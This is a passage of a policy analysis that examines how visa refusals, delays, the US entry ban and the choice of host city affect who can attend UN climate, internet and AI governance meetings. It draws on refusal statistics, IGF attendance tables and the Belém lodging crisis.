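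Consulates weigh an applicant's purpose, means of support and will to return home, the European Commission told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, for *Tighter borders bar poor nations from summits*. The will to return is the hardest to document because it concerns the future, and on paper a young campaigner with no house, no children and a short-term contract looks much like someone who plans to stay. Roaa, a 24-year-old Sudanese medical student and climate activist, prepared for nearly two months to attend the June 2025 climate talks in Bonn. She submitted letters of support and details of her job, studies and bank accounts. Germany refused her in less than 48 hours for lack of evidence that she would go back. Roaa had left Sudan in 2023 because of the war and was living elsewhere in the Middle East, so it is hard to see what evidence would have been enough.

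US law is stricter on this point. It presumes that visitor visa applicants intend to immigrate, and they have to prove otherwise.

Time is the other difficulty. Under the EU's visa code, which Switzerland also applies, travellers should normally apply at least 15 days before a trip, and the consulate has 15 days to decide, or up to 45 in individual cases. For the first AI Dialogue, on 6 July 2026, that meant applying by 21 June. ITU's members could register until 25 June, so anyone who needed a visa and registered in the last four days did so after the normal visa deadline.

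The Heinrich Böll Foundation's fellowship closed its applications 49 days before the same meeting. If a consulate took 45 days to process a visa application, only four days would have remained to choose the fellows, issue the letters and find an appointment. Processing in 15 days would have left about a month, which is feasible where appointments are easy to get.

Late funding can harm a visa application as much as late accreditation, because an applicant who depends on a sponsor can't prove they have enough money for the trip until the sponsor has decided. The sponsor may be waiting for the accreditation, and the applicant's employer may be waiting for both the accreditation and the funding.

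A late refusal also wastes the money already spent. Joseph Robert Linda, a Ugandan HIV campaigner, told Context that he had raised about $4,000 from sponsors for flights, visa and hotel to attend the 2024 International AIDS Conference in Munich. His visa was refused three or four days before the opening, too late to appeal. Africans paid about 60 million euros in 2024 for rejected Schengen visa applications, according to the British research group LAGO Collective.

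People refused a German visa used to be able to file a free objection, although it often took months. Stewart and Bishop report that Germany ended this option on 1 July 2025, so applicants must now apply again or go to court, which can take years and cost thousands. Only a new application can help someone whose meeting is three weeks away.

### What the official refusal rates measure

The latest official figures show very large differences between countries. The US State Department's *Adjusted Refusal Rate* covers B visas, the ordinary visas for business visits and tourism, in the fiscal year ending in September 2025. For Europe, VisasNews' *More than 10 million Schengen visas issued in 2025* summarises data the European Commission released in May 2026.

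| | US visitor visas refused, by nationality | Schengen visas refused, by place of application |
|---|---|---|
| Senegal | 74.0% | over 51% |
| Ghana | 64.3% | 46.5% |
| DR Congo | 63.4% | over 40% |
| Nigeria | 57.0% | nearly 48% |
| China | 20.2% | just over 4% |
| Saudi Arabia | 6.0% | about 6% |

The US refused 69.5% of Nepalese visa applicants, 68.2% of Kenyans, 57.6% of Ugandans and 53.4% of Malawians, compared with 22.0% of Indians, 14.9% of Brazilians and 11.7% of South Africans. Schengen consulates refused 14.8% of nearly 12 million applications.

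The two columns are not strictly comparable. The European Commission's *Short-stay visas issued by Schengen countries* (2024) shows that the European data are grouped by the country where people applied. A Nigerian engineer who applies in Dubai counts towards the United Arab Emirates' figures, so the data do not give a Schengen refusal rate for Nigerians.

Neither column measures how often consulates refuse conference delegates. A national refusal rate depends heavily on who applies. The American rate for Canadians is 53.1%, more than twice the rate for Indians, although the US hardly regards Canadians as a greater risk. Most Canadians need no visa to visit, and those who do apply are an unusual group. The rate for Micronesians, who can also normally enter without a visa, is 100%.

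Delegates are also unusual applicants, and those who travel for their governments use other types of visa. In October 2026 the President of the General Assembly named the UN ambassador of Saint Kitts and Nevis one of two co-chairs of the 2027 AI Dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *South Korean Envoy Named Co-Chair of 2027 U.N. AI Governance Dialogue* (2026). The US refused 35.1% of visitor visa applicants from that country, but that rate doesn't affect whether its ambassador can chair a meeting in New York.

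Two organisations have given figures for people who already had a place at a conference and the money to go. Since 2022, an average of two of IIED's 12 trainees a year, or about 17%, have failed to get a German visa, according to Stewart and Bishop. At the 2024 AIDS conference, 85% of scholarship recipients got a visa, the organisers told Root. For these groups, the chance of entry given accreditation and funding in the participation chain was therefore about 0.83 to 0.85.

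These failure rates are far below the refusal rates for ordinary applicants in Senegal or Ghana, which suggests that having a sponsor and assistance with paperwork helps. But the numbers are small. If IIED's average covers four years, it describes about 48 people, and the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. We also do not know which countries the trainees and scholarship holders came from. Careful preparation does not seem to remove the risk, since national heads of delegation had nominated the IIED trainees and the institute had helped them with their applications.

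### Refused, too late, or never applied

Someone may miss a conference because a consulate refused them a visa, because they are still waiting for a decision, or because they never applied. Official statistics record refusals well but late decisions poorly, and they don't count people who never applied.

Suppose 100 people have accreditation and funding to attend a meeting. Twenty never apply for a visa, because the nearest consulate is abroad or because they expect a refusal. Of the 80 who apply, consulates refuse 17 before the meeting and answer 12 only after it, approving nine and refusing three. The other 51 attend. The official refusal rate is 25% (20 of 80), with the nine late approvals counted as successes, but the visa system has kept away 49 of the 100.

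The best-known case in digital policy is RightsCon, a conference on human rights and technology that the advocacy group Access Now held in Costa Rica in June 2023. Access Now told Context that more than 300 participants could not attend because of visa problems. Obioma Adesewa Okonkwo, a Nigerian lawyer with a speaking slot, applied several months in advance but cancelled the trip and asked to join online when the date approached without a decision. The application was still undecided when the conference opened and was later refused, so Costa Rica's statistics would presumably record it as a refusal rather than a late decision.

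Access Now said that Costa Rica had agreed to give participants visas on arrival, but that border officers did not honour the agreement. One of the group's board members wrote that officers had held many Black and brown participants for up to three hours and deported some. Costa Rica's foreign minister replied that the 300 had failed to meet the minimum requirements for entry. The 300 therefore probably include people who were refused, people whose decisions came late, and people who relied on the promised visa on arrival. Neither side has published how many were in each group.

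The UN climate secretariat holds preparatory talks every June in Bonn, where it is based. At a COP, the host government typically offers accredited delegates free and fast visas. According to Stewart and Bishop, Germany has no special process for Bonn, so negotiators from poor countries apply in the same way as tourists, and consulates have refused even people who had been to the talks several times. These obstacles matter because governments refine draft texts in Bonn, the poorest countries coordinate their positions there, and many new negotiators attend their first negotiations there.

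AI researchers have had similar trouble. In 2019 Canada refused visas to more than a dozen African researchers who planned to attend a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in Vancouver. Officials doubted that they would leave Canada afterwards. Canada had also refused visas to African participants the year before, when the conference was in Montreal. Such reports show that the problem exists, but they can't be used to calculate a refusal rate because they come from the people refused and seldom include the number who applied.

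Among academics more broadly, 9% of those from Europe and North America had visa difficulties, compared with 33% of those from Africa and 40% of those from Asia, according to data Root cites. The problem persisted in June 2026, when African and Asian experts could not get EU visas for a world congress in Portugal on reducing deaths in childbirth, according to AFP's *African, Asian experts denied EU visas for major midwives summit* (2026).

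People who never apply could easily outnumber those who are refused, because a 70% refusal rate is public knowledge and a sensible researcher may decide not to spend a month's pay on an application that will probably be refused.

### What the United States owes to UN visitors

When an international body meets on a state's territory, the two usually sign a host country agreement, in which the state promises facilities, immunities and entry for participants. The agreement for UN headquarters in New York is the Headquarters Agreement of 1947.

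Section 11 forbids American authorities to impede travel to and from the headquarters by certain people. They include:

- representatives of member states, and UN officials
- experts on missions for the UN
- journalists with UN accreditation
- representatives of NGOs that the UN recognises for consultation under Article 71 of its Charter
- other people whom the UN invites to the headquarters on official business

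Under section 12, this duty applies regardless of relations between the US and the visitor's government. Under section 13, the US must issue any visas these people need free of charge and as promptly as possible. It may ask for reasonable evidence that someone belongs to one of the groups, and it keeps full control over the entry of everyone else.

The protection therefore extends well beyond diplomats, but it does not cover everyone with a badge. The UN's Economic and Social Council grants Article 71 status, which many small organisations don't have. A university lecturer, a start-up founder or a campaigner from an organisation without that status is covered only if invited "on official business", a phrase the agreement does not define.

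The US and other governments have disagreed for decades about how far the US duty to admit people to UN meetings goes. When Congress approved the UN Headquarters Agreement in 1947, it added that nothing in the agreement weakened the country's right to safeguard its own security. Most other governments think the agreement contains no such exception. In 1988 the US cited security when it refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, and the General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva.

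Short visits are also disputed. In a 2023 resolution, *Report of the Committee on Relations with the Host Country*, the UN General Assembly stressed that the UN's convention on immunities does not distinguish between permanent and visiting representatives. On that reading, an official who flies in for two days has the same claim under the convention as an ambassador who lives in Manhattan.

The UN committee that hears such complaints adopts its reports by consensus, as it did with its 2025 report (Michail, 2025, *Statement by the Chair*). Because the US is a member, the committee can record a dispute with it but can't find against it. The agreement also provides for arbitration, but only the UN or the US can start it, so a person whose visa doesn't arrive cannot.

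Visa access has not steadily worsened. In 2023 many governments praised American progress on visas, while others raised unresolved cases, according to the United Nations' *Taking Up Report, Sixth Committee Speakers Welcome Host Country’s Progress Issuing Visas*. News Made Clear's *UN delegations raise concerns over US visa decisions* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Assembly expressed serious concern about refusals and delays, but also noted that the share of visas not issued had fallen somewhat. The Assembly gave no figure for that share.

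### The entry ban and its exceptions

Since 1 January 2026 the US has fully or partly barred nationals of 39 countries, as well as holders of Palestinian Authority travel documents. The ban was still in effect on 1 September, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump’s Travel Ban and Visa Pause, by Country*. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) notes that it has no end date.

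Nationals of 19 countries, including Afghanistan, Mali and Laos, can get neither immigrant nor visitor visas to the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Expanded “Travel Ban” to Take Effect January 1, 2026* counts 12 countries from an earlier ban and seven additions. A partial ban on another 19 countries also covers the B visas that conference visitors normally use. Boston University's *US Entry Ban Expanded to Additional Countries* lists Nigeria, Senegal, Tanzania, Malawi, Zambia and Zimbabwe among them. Nationals of 38 countries, about a fifth of the UN's members, therefore cannot get a new visitor visa in the ordinary way. For a 39th country, Turkmenistan, the ban applies only to immigrants.

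In August 2026 a federal judge struck down a separate suspension of visas for people from 75 countries. That suspension applied to people moving to the US permanently, so the ruling does not help a delegate visiting for two days.

The exceptions matter a great deal for UN meetings. The ban does not apply to anyone who already had a valid visa when it began, or to dual nationals travelling on the passport of an unlisted country. JD Supra's *Updated Summary of the Travel Ban and its Impact Post December 16* also lists exempt visa types, including the C-2 and the A and G visas that governments and international organisations use.

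The little-known C-2 visa may be the most important item on the list for civil society. US immigration law created it for people in transit to the UN headquarters as journalists, representatives of recognised NGOs or invitees under section 11, and it confines them to the area around the headquarters. The ban applies to a Malawian campaigner who requests a B visa, but not to one who requests a C-2, provided the consulate accepts that section 11 applies.

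An exemption from the ban is not a right to a visa, however, as governments found in September 2026.

### The General Assembly of September 2026

World leaders gather in New York each September for the UN General Assembly's high-level week. In 2026 the US refused visas to the Palestinian delegation for a second year running. *Trump administration again denies visas for Palestinian delegation* (Lee, 2026) reports the State Department's reasons, which were that Palestinian officials had pursued Israel in international courts, kept paying stipends to the families of prisoners convicted of attacks, and failed to keep earlier commitments. These reasons are close to the kind of political dispute that section 12 was meant to exclude, and none of them concerns overstaying. The EU asked Washington to reconsider in view of its obligations as host (EEAS, *UNGA81/Palestine*).

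Palestine is a UN observer, not a member, so under the UN's interpretation its delegates enter as invitees. Unaffiliated researchers and small charities would have to rely on the same category in May.

Other governments lost some of their delegates. The US refused a visa to a Russian deputy foreign minister, according to the Hindustan Times' *US denies visa to Russia's deputy foreign minister ahead of UNGA session* (2026). It also refused visas to members of the Iranian president's delegation, including the communications team, according to Oduah's *US refuses visas for Iran UN delegation members* (2026), which cites Iranian state media. Sudan's leader was still waiting for an answer when the session opened, and by November Sudan's representative was describing the case as a denial.

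The Ugandan case may be the most relevant to ordinary delegations. Uganda normally sends 30 to 50 officials but this time sent five, including the vice-president, according to Bociurkiw (2026) in *The Great UN Guest-List Purge*, citing the Ugandan newspaper the *Monitor*. Bociurkiw, a columnist, also had the impression that there were fewer African voices than usual at events around the Assembly, and heard from people who had travelled through third countries.

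Even if the figure is right, the cause is uncertain. Uganda is not among the 39 countries, but *Ebola or Politics?* (The Independent Uganda, 2026) reports that the US was enforcing Ebola restrictions on travellers linked to Uganda and kept them in October, although the outbreak there had officially ended in August. The agreement allows reasonable health rules, so such a measure may be lawful where a political refusal would not be. Whatever the cause, five people are too few to follow several committees at once, though they can deliver a speech.

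According to News Made Clear, the American representative told the Assembly's legal committee on 6 November that her government took its obligations seriously. She invited missions to bring their concerns to the US mission but did not address the Palestinian or Sudanese cases.

### Who could enter for the AI Dialogue in May 2027

Any forecast of who will be allowed in for the New York session on 3 and 4 May could quickly become wrong, because a president can extend or lift an entry ban by proclamation and an outbreak can bring new health rules within days.

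If the rules of autumn 2026 still apply, most governments should be able to fill their seats. Nearly all have diplomats living in New York who need no new visa, and officials from capitals fall under section 11 and the exempt visa types. The absentees are likely to be ministry specialists, the people who know the subject best, from countries in Uganda's position. Fewer heads of state will attend the AI Dialogue than the high-level week, so I expect fewer refusals aimed at particular leaders.

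People from outside government will probably find it harder to enter. For those from the 38 countries, entry depends almost entirely on whether a consulate treats accreditation for the AI Dialogue as an invitation on official business. The UN has a good argument that it should, because the General Assembly opened the meeting to people from outside government and the organisers checked every application in 2026 before approving it. The US government could answer that filling in a form on an open website is not the same as being invited, and that Congress cannot have meant to give treaty rights to several thousand conference visitors.

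The record so far is not encouraging. Hamira Kobusingye, a Ugandan climate activist, told Context that the US had refused her a visa for the UN Water Conference in New York in March 2023. Asked about such cases, the State Department said that it took its duties as host seriously and that a consular officer decides each application under US law. Kobusingye's account does not include the type of visa, and applying for a more suitable one might have changed the outcome.

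Delegates from unlisted countries apply for visas in the ordinary way. Nepal is unlisted, but the US refused seven in ten Nepalese applicants for visitor visas in fiscal 2025. The head of Digital Rights Nepal, who attended the Geneva meeting with sponsorship, would probably have a better chance than the average applicant with a UN letter and a record of returning home, but nobody can say how much better.

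### The host states' case

Consular officers have reasons to be cautious. Some visitors do overstay, and an officer has only a few minutes and a folder of papers to guess who will. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Trump administration has defended the ban by pointing to overstays, to weak record-keeping and vetting in some countries, and to governments that refuse to take back deportees. If every conference letter guaranteed a visa, people would start selling the letters, and applicants would seek out obscure conferences to get one.

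Fairness is another argument for judging all visa applicants by the same rules. A grandmother who wants to see a newborn grandchild has no secretariat to lobby for her, and it isn't obvious that a policy researcher deserves a shorter wait. Uniform rules protect officials from pressure to favor well-connected applicants.

These arguments are good reasons to check applications, but poor reasons to refuse an applicant whom a government or the UN has already vetted. A country's overstay and refusal rates cover everyone who visits or applies, so they reveal little about its climate negotiators. Stewart and Bishop object that there is no public data on how many delegates overstay, but that doesn't show that the number is small. A host country that records departures could compare them with the list of badge holders and publish a count, which would be better evidence than anecdotes.

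States also do not hold firmly to equal treatment when they want to host an event. COP hosts offer free and fast visas, and the US exempted athletes and coaches from its travel ban for the World Cup. In New York, the US has accepted a special duty by treaty in return for the considerable benefits of hosting the UN. The host's case for equal treatment is therefore strongest when the visitor is unaffiliated and wrote their own invitation, and weakest when the visitor is a delegate of a state whose politics the host dislikes.

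### Remedies within the visa system

After the Geneva meeting, five civil society coalitions used the Global Network Initiative's joint report of July 2026 to ask the UN secretariat for logistical support in getting visas, especially for people from developing countries. They did not specify what kind of support they meant, though its value depends heavily on which kind it is.

Help with forms is useful but limited. IIED gives its trainees documents, money, guidance and support through appeals, and still loses about one in six. The UN climate secretariat told Context that it has no influence over visa decisions. The secretariat of the AI Dialogue is in a stronger position in New York because of the 1947 agreement. It could address each invitation to a named person, describe the visit as official business under section 11, tell the recipient which visa to request, and send the US mission the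 complete list of invitees. These steps would not bind a consular officer, but they would give the officer a reason to approve the visa. The agreement also lets the Secretary-General ask the American authorities to discuss easier entry for visitors who lack section 11 rights.

Earlier accreditation is the easiest remedy because the UN controls the timetable. Ideally, accreditation letters for May would go out in January, before sponsors have finished choosing whom to fund. A conditional letter, which confirms a place if funding and a visa follow, would stop the accreditor, sponsor and consulate from waiting for one another. Earlier accreditation would help people who would otherwise get a late decision or give up before applying. It would not help applicants whom a consulate refuses on the merits, but these may well be a smaller group.

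Dedicated visa channels have a mixed record. For the 2024 AIDS conference, the German authorities agreed to a "quick and unbureaucratic working relationship", yet 91 delegates reported difficulties, the organisers told Root. The number might have been higher without the arrangement. RightsCon was promised visas on arrival, but the officers at the airport evidently did not honour the promise. Such an agreement needs to be in writing, include the border police as well as the foreign ministry, and be made early enough for airlines to know about it.

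Faster visa appointments also don't change the criteria for approval. The State Department set up priority appointments for the 2026 World Cup. But in June the international association of sports journalists complained that the US had refused "many" accredited reporters from Iran and several African countries, according to allAfrica's *World Cup Visa Row Escalates As Journalists Face Entry Denials* (2026).

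Organisers may try to avoid visa problems by inviting people who already hold a visa. About half of the Schengen visas issued in 2025 allow several entries, and the American ban does not apply to people whose visas predate it. This approach would fill seats in New York at little risk to the sponsor, but it would favour people who have travelled before and so add to the advantage that regular participants already have. It would be fairer for host states to give delegates who complete a first trip without problems a visa valid for several years, which would also save consulates work.

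Faster reviews of visa refusals would help some applicants whom consulates reject over a missing document. Stewart and Bishop want hosts to explain rejections clearly and offer an appeal that does not require a lawsuit. For conferences, the appeal would also need a deadline of perhaps ten days, so that delegates who win can still attend. If too many delegates still cannot get visas, organisers can move the meeting to another country.

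The UN could also find out how large each type of loss is. If about 4,200 people registered for Geneva and 3,000 came, it has the email addresses of about 1,200 people who stayed away. It could ask them whether they applied for a visa, when they got an answer and what the answer was. Many will have stayed at home because of money or a clash of dates, and some won't reply. But even a few hundred answers would give the first real estimate of the entry rate for an AI governance meeting. They would also arrive in time for the secretariat to decide before May whether to focus on sending letters earlier or on arguing with consulates.

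## How the choice of city changes the attendance

When organisers move a meeting to another city, they change who needs a visa, who faces a long flight, who can come by bus and how much a room costs. They seldom choose the city for these reasons, since most hosts volunteer.

### Who picks the city

The COPs rotate among the UN's five regional groups: Africa, Asia-Pacific, Eastern Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean, and "Western Europe and Others", which includes North America and Australia. The governments in that year's group have to agree on a host, so any of them can block a candidate. Russia would not accept an EU member for 2024, and Azerbaijan became host only 11 months before the conference. Australia and Turkey both wanted to host the 2026 conference, and in November 2025 they agreed that Antalya would be the venue and Australia would lead the negotiations. If no country offers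 to host, the conference goes to Bonn.

*Internet Governance*, from Global Partners Digital, explains that the IGF meets in a different country each year and relies on governments to offer to host. Germany first offered two years before the 2019 forum in Berlin, according to the IGF. A host also gets some say over the content, and a German official co-chaired the IGF's programme meetings that year. For the 2022 forum in Addis Ababa, the head of the secretariat justified the choice by citing the African Union's headquarters, the UN's economic commission for Africa and the city's many diplomats, according to a session report from the Association for Progressive Communications, APC (2022). These are reasons the city would be convenient for governments, but they don't cover flights, which might have mattered to a campaigner from Senegal.

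The UN General Assembly decided in advance that the AI Dialogue would alternate between Geneva and New York, with each session attached to an existing UN meeting. In 2027 that meeting is the yearly forum on science, technology and innovation for the UN's development goals. The rule avoids arguments over hosting, but it confines the Dialogue to two very expensive cities.

The series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England has no such rule. A government volunteers to host, draws up the guest list and largely sets the theme. Britain hosted in November 2023, South Korea in May 2024, France in February 2025 and India in February 2026. Switzerland will host next, in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026).

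### Five internet forums in four regions

From 2021 to 2025, the IGF met in four of the UN's five regions. This is close to a natural experiment, because the subject and the organisers stayed roughly the same while the city changed. The table shows each region's percentage of participants, online and in person, from the statistics the IGF publishes after each forum.

| Region | Katowice 2021 | Addis Ababa 2022 | Kyoto 2023 | Riyadh 2024 | Lillestrøm 2025 |
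|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 19 | 44 (host) | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Asia-Pacific | 13 | 15 | 57 (host) | 50 (host) | 16 |
| Eastern Europe | 32 (host) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 6 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Western Europe and Others | 23 | 21 | 20 | 16 | 50 (host) |
| Intergovernmental organisations | 7 | 8 | 5 | 17 | 6 |
| Badges collected on site | 2,734 | 2,520 | 6,279 | 7,343 | 3,435 |

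The host's region had the largest share of attendance every time. Africa's share fell by 36 percentage points between Addis Ababa and Kyoto, and Eastern Europe's fell by 28 points after Katowice. Latin America, which did not host, never reached 10%.

The IGF gives two sets of figures for its 2025 meeting in Lillestrøm, outside Oslo, with Western Europe and Others at 63% in the text and 50% in the chart. The table uses the chart's figures because they fit the changes from 2024 reported on the same page. The text's figures may cover only the people in the room, which would make the host effect there even stronger, but the IGF does not define them on that page.

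Percentages can also mislead when total attendance changes. About 2,250 Africans took part in the Addis Ababa forum (44% of 5,120) and about 740 in the Kyoto forum (8% of 9,279), so African participation fell in number as well as share. But Africa's 19% share in Katowice was about 1,970 of 10,371 people, not many fewer than in Addis Ababa. The Katowice total is inflated, because the IGF's own infographic labels the same 10,371 as registrations, and most of those people were not in Poland. Even so, part of Africa's high share in Addis Ababa in 2022 came from a fall in the number of other participants. Western Europe and Others made up about a fifth of participants in both Addis Ababa (about 1,075 people) and Kyoto (about 1,860).

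The measure closest to the question of who shapes the rules is the share from countries below the UN's "very high" level of human development. It was 36% for IGF participants in the Katowice year, 67% for Addis Ababa and 47% for Kyoto. For Lillestrøm it was under 30%. (The Riyadh figures use different categories.)

### Taking out the host's own citizens

Attendance from a region can rise when it hosts a meeting, either because the host country's citizens can attend without travelling abroad or because people from neighbouring countries find the trip easier. Only the easier trip helps a researcher in Uganda when the meeting is in Ethiopia.

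The IGF's yearly statistics rank the countries with the most participants, and the host always comes first, but they do not give the number of host nationals. The share of host nationals that would be needed to explain the whole increase in the host region's attendance share can still be calculated. If the region's share is r and host nationals are a share h of all participants, the region's share among everyone else is (r − h) / (1 − h). Setting this equal to n, the region's average share when another region hosts, gives h = (r − n) / (1 − n).

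| Forum | Host region's share (%) | Its average share when others host (%) | Share of host nationals that would explain the whole gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katowice | 32 | 4 | 29 |
| Addis Ababa | 44 | 13 | 36 |
| Kyoto | 57 | 14.7 | 50 |
| Riyadh | 50 | 14.7 | 41 |
| Lillestrøm | 50 | 20 | 38 |

If Ethiopians made up 36% of participants in 2022, the rest of Africa gained nothing from having the forum on the continent. If Ethiopians made up 25%, other Africans made up 25% of the remaining participants, nearly double their usual share.

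The true figures may be high. Ethiopia supplied about 45% of views of the Addis Ababa livestream, according to the IGF. Japan supplied 53% the next year and Saudi Arabia 49% the year after. All three exceed the levels in the table, but watching a stream is much easier than attending, so this is weak evidence about who attended in person.

The country rankings suggest that the hosts' neighbours gained some attendance too. Nepal, Sri Lanka and Cambodia were among the leading countries at the IGF in Kyoto and at none of the other four forums. Pakistan, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt appear only in the Riyadh list, though it is longer than the others. In Katowice, the only Eastern European country in the top ten besides Poland was Russia, which also made the lists for Addis Ababa and Riyadh. I think that host nationals account for most of the regional gain, and that the rest varies with how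 well the host is connected to its neighbours.

A forum full of host nationals can still be worthwhile. In *From fellow travellers to active drivers*, a case study of African civil society at the IGF, Estherhuysen (2025) reports that hosting influenced Ethiopia's AI policy framework and its data protection law. A country may therefore gain more from hosting the meeting than from sending delegates to one abroad, but only one country a year gets this benefit.

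### Bigger crowds from fewer countries

*Beyond Multistakeholder Tokenism* (van der Spuy and Agüera Reneses, 2021) covers an earlier period, from the first forum in 2006 to Berlin in 2019. The researchers found that the location changed the regional mix of attendees but had no significant effect on total attendance. Latin Americans made up a larger share of attendees in Brazil and Mexico, as did Africans in Nairobi and Sharm El-Sheikh. At Vilnius in 2010, 77% of in-person attendees came from Eastern or Western Europe, according to the IGF. The researchers also correctly predicted that Poland would draw more Eastern Europeans in 2021.

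Their finding about totals now looks weaker. On-site attendance in Riyadh was almost three times that in Addis Ababa two years earlier. The pandemic reduced attendance at the first of the recent meetings, but it does not explain why attendance halved again in 2025.

The Riyadh forum drew more people than those in Lillestrøm or Berlin, but from fewer countries. Its participants came from 144 UN member states, according to the IGF's summary report, which gives a slightly lower attendance of 7,194. IGF figures show that Lillestrøm had fewer than half as many people but 165 member states, and that Berlin had 3,679 people from 161 countries in 2019. Organisers can raise attendance by choosing a host that can fill the hall with its own officials and companies, but the country count is a better measure of breadth.

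Rotating the host city spreads attendance over time. Africans averaged 19% of participants over the five recent forums, close to Africa's share of the world's population, so their average representation ratio is about 1. In single years it ranged from about 0.4 in Kyoto to 2.3 in Addis Ababa. The Asia-Pacific group averaged 30% of participants but has about 58% of the world's population, so its ratio was roughly 0.5, even though it hosted twice.

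The poorest countries gained less from rotating the host city. Van der Spuy and Agüera Reneses found that the least developed countries supplied about 5% of participants each year from 2015 to 2019, roughly 0.4 times their share of world population. Their attendance peaked at 179 people, or 8% of participants, in Egypt in 2009. One dataset gives 13% for Istanbul in 2014, but its total for that year looks far too low. Even a shorter flight costs money, and the IGF's travel support reached only 130 people in 2025.

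The next forum opens in Nairobi on 14 December 2026, according to the IGF. If the pattern holds, Africa's share of attendees should rise from 14% to above 40%. The secretariat could make that figure much more useful by also publishing how many of them are Kenyan.

### What changes along with the city

Meetings held in different cities always differ in other ways too. The IGF more than doubled in size between 2006 and 2019, so a later host city looks more attractive than an earlier one, whatever its merits. Since the pandemic, online participation has also changed the totals. Van der Spuy and Agüera Reneses found that registration forms sometimes recorded the country of birth and sometimes the country of residence, which would count a Ghanaian living in Berlin as African one year and Western European the next.

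The host country's politics affect who attends, especially among campaigners. Civil society's share of participants fell from 24% in Kyoto to 12% in Riyadh. Estherhuysen, who chaired the IGF's advisory group in 2020 and 2021, attributes this to organisations not wanting to travel to, or appear to support, a country where they felt digital rights were not respected. The estimated number of civil society participants also fell, from about 2,200 to 1,200, so a larger crowd does not fully explain the drop. Civil society's share recovered to 32% in Norway. Governments supplied 48% of participants in the IGF's Riyadh statistics, three times their share in Kyoto. Women's share fell from 38% in Kyoto to 31% in Riyadh.

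This fits Estherhuysen's explanation well, though the Riyadh meeting also took place in mid-December, when charities may have had little travel money left. The attendance figures also don't distinguish people who chose to stay away on principle from those who could not come because they had no visa.

The venue can also affect which topics are discussed. The DNS Research Federation analysed the text of IGF documents from 2016 to 2023 and found that mentions of community networks peaked in 2018–19 and again at the Addis Ababa forum. Community networks are small internet networks that local people own and run, usually where commercial providers see no profit. Several sessions in Ethiopia discussed their role in Africa. Perhaps more Africans came and raised the topic, or perhaps the organisers put it on the programme and it attracted more Africans. Some of the change in attendance that seems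 to come from distance may therefore come from the agenda.

### Climate conferences and their badges

Attendance at the climate COPs is harder to compare by region. A government can give its badges to business people, campaigners and even foreigners, and observer organisations receive quotas. A delegation's size therefore depends on how freely its government hands out badges as well as on how many people wanted to come. We can still compare hosts' delegations using the UN climate secretariat's provisional lists.

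| Conference | Region | Registered, approximately | Host's delegation | Host's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COP26, Glasgow, 2021 | Western Europe and Others | 39,500 | 230 | 0.6% |
| COP28, Dubai, 2023 | Asia-Pacific | 97,000 | 4,409 | 4.5% |
| COP29, Baku, 2024 | Eastern Europe | 67,000 | 2,229 | 3.3% |
| COP30, Belém, 2025 | Latin America and Caribbean | 56,000 | 3,805 | 6.8% |

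Host delegations are a small part of these crowds, although many more host nationals attend with observer badges or as staff. Excluding the host's delegation, registrations fell by about 19% from Baku to Belém, compared with 16% when everyone is counted.

Brazil's figures show that a government can send a large delegation without hosting. Brazil registered 479 people for Glasgow, 3,081 for Dubai and 1,914 for Baku. When it hosted in Belém, its delegation was twice as large as in Baku but only 24% larger than in Dubai, which is some 12,000 kilometres from Belém. Comparing Belém with Baku alone would therefore overstate the effect of hosting.

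Rules on access and protest also changed with the host city. Pandemic restrictions in Glasgow kept many observers out of the negotiating rooms. The next three hosts, Egypt, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan, all tightly limit public protest, while Belém had large marches again. For a campaigner whose influence depends on being seen in the street, attending was more useful in Belém than in Dubai, but attendance tables don't record this difference.

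### A bed in Belém

Brazil chose Belém, a city at the mouth of the Amazon, so that governments would negotiate beside the forest they were discussing. The city normally had about 18,000 hotel beds, and organisers expected around 45,000 visitors. By July 2025, four months before the conference, some delegations were receiving quotes of around $700 per person per night. The UN's daily allowance for delegates from poorer countries was then about $150.

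Twelve nights at $700 cost $8,400, of which the allowance would have covered about $1,800. The IPCC budgets only about $5,000 for an entire journey. A ministry with $10,000 to spend on lodging can keep four people in Belém for the whole conference at $200 a night, but only one at $700. When lodging prices rise, countries therefore send smaller delegations before they stop attending altogether, and they are likely to cut specialists first.

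African negotiators raised the problem at an emergency meeting of the conference's governing bureau in late July, and some governments asked Brazil to move at least part of the event. Brazil refused, but it hired two cruise ships with about 6,000 beds, held the leaders' summit several days early to spread demand, and offered each of 73 least developed countries and small island states 15 rooms at $100 to $200 a night. The UN raised its allowance to just under $200. Shortly before the opening, Brazil also offered poorer delegations a few free cabins.

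Almost every country registered in the end, so the worst predictions were wrong. But the subsidised rooms were for government delegations, so charities and Indigenous organisations from other countries had to find their own lodging. A small ministry that had cut its team in August could not easily rebuild it in October. The cost affected rich countries too, and Austria's president stayed at home because of it. The lodging problem could explain the fall in registrations since Baku, but so could declining interest after two very large conferences.

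Glasgow had a milder version of the same problem in 2021. Room prices rose to several times their usual level, many participants commuted from Edinburgh, and campaigners set up a network of residents who lent out spare rooms. Commuting took time, which matters when negotiations run past midnight. Glasgow is a well-connected city in a rich country, so the problem extends beyond the Amazon. It arises whenever tens of thousands of people need beds in a place with too few, and landlords know the dates a year ahead.

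Geneva and New York have many more hotel rooms than Belém, and their AI meetings are much smaller, so an outright shortage is less likely there. To avoid Belém's trouble, a host could reserve a block of rooms at capped prices before announcing the dates and keep some of them for people outside government.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Attendance at the AI summits grew from about 150 guests at Bletchley, a country house, to over half a million visitors at the New Delhi summit of 16–20 February 2026, which included a trade fair. The Bletchley declaration was backed by the EU and 28 countries, including China, India and Brazil but only three African states. Paris drew more than 1,000 participants, and about 60 countries signed its statement. New Delhi drew delegations from more than 100 countries and international organisations, and had 92 signatories by March. These figures come from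 *Leading Global Artificial Intelligence Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), a brief by the South Centre, a think tank of developing-country governments.

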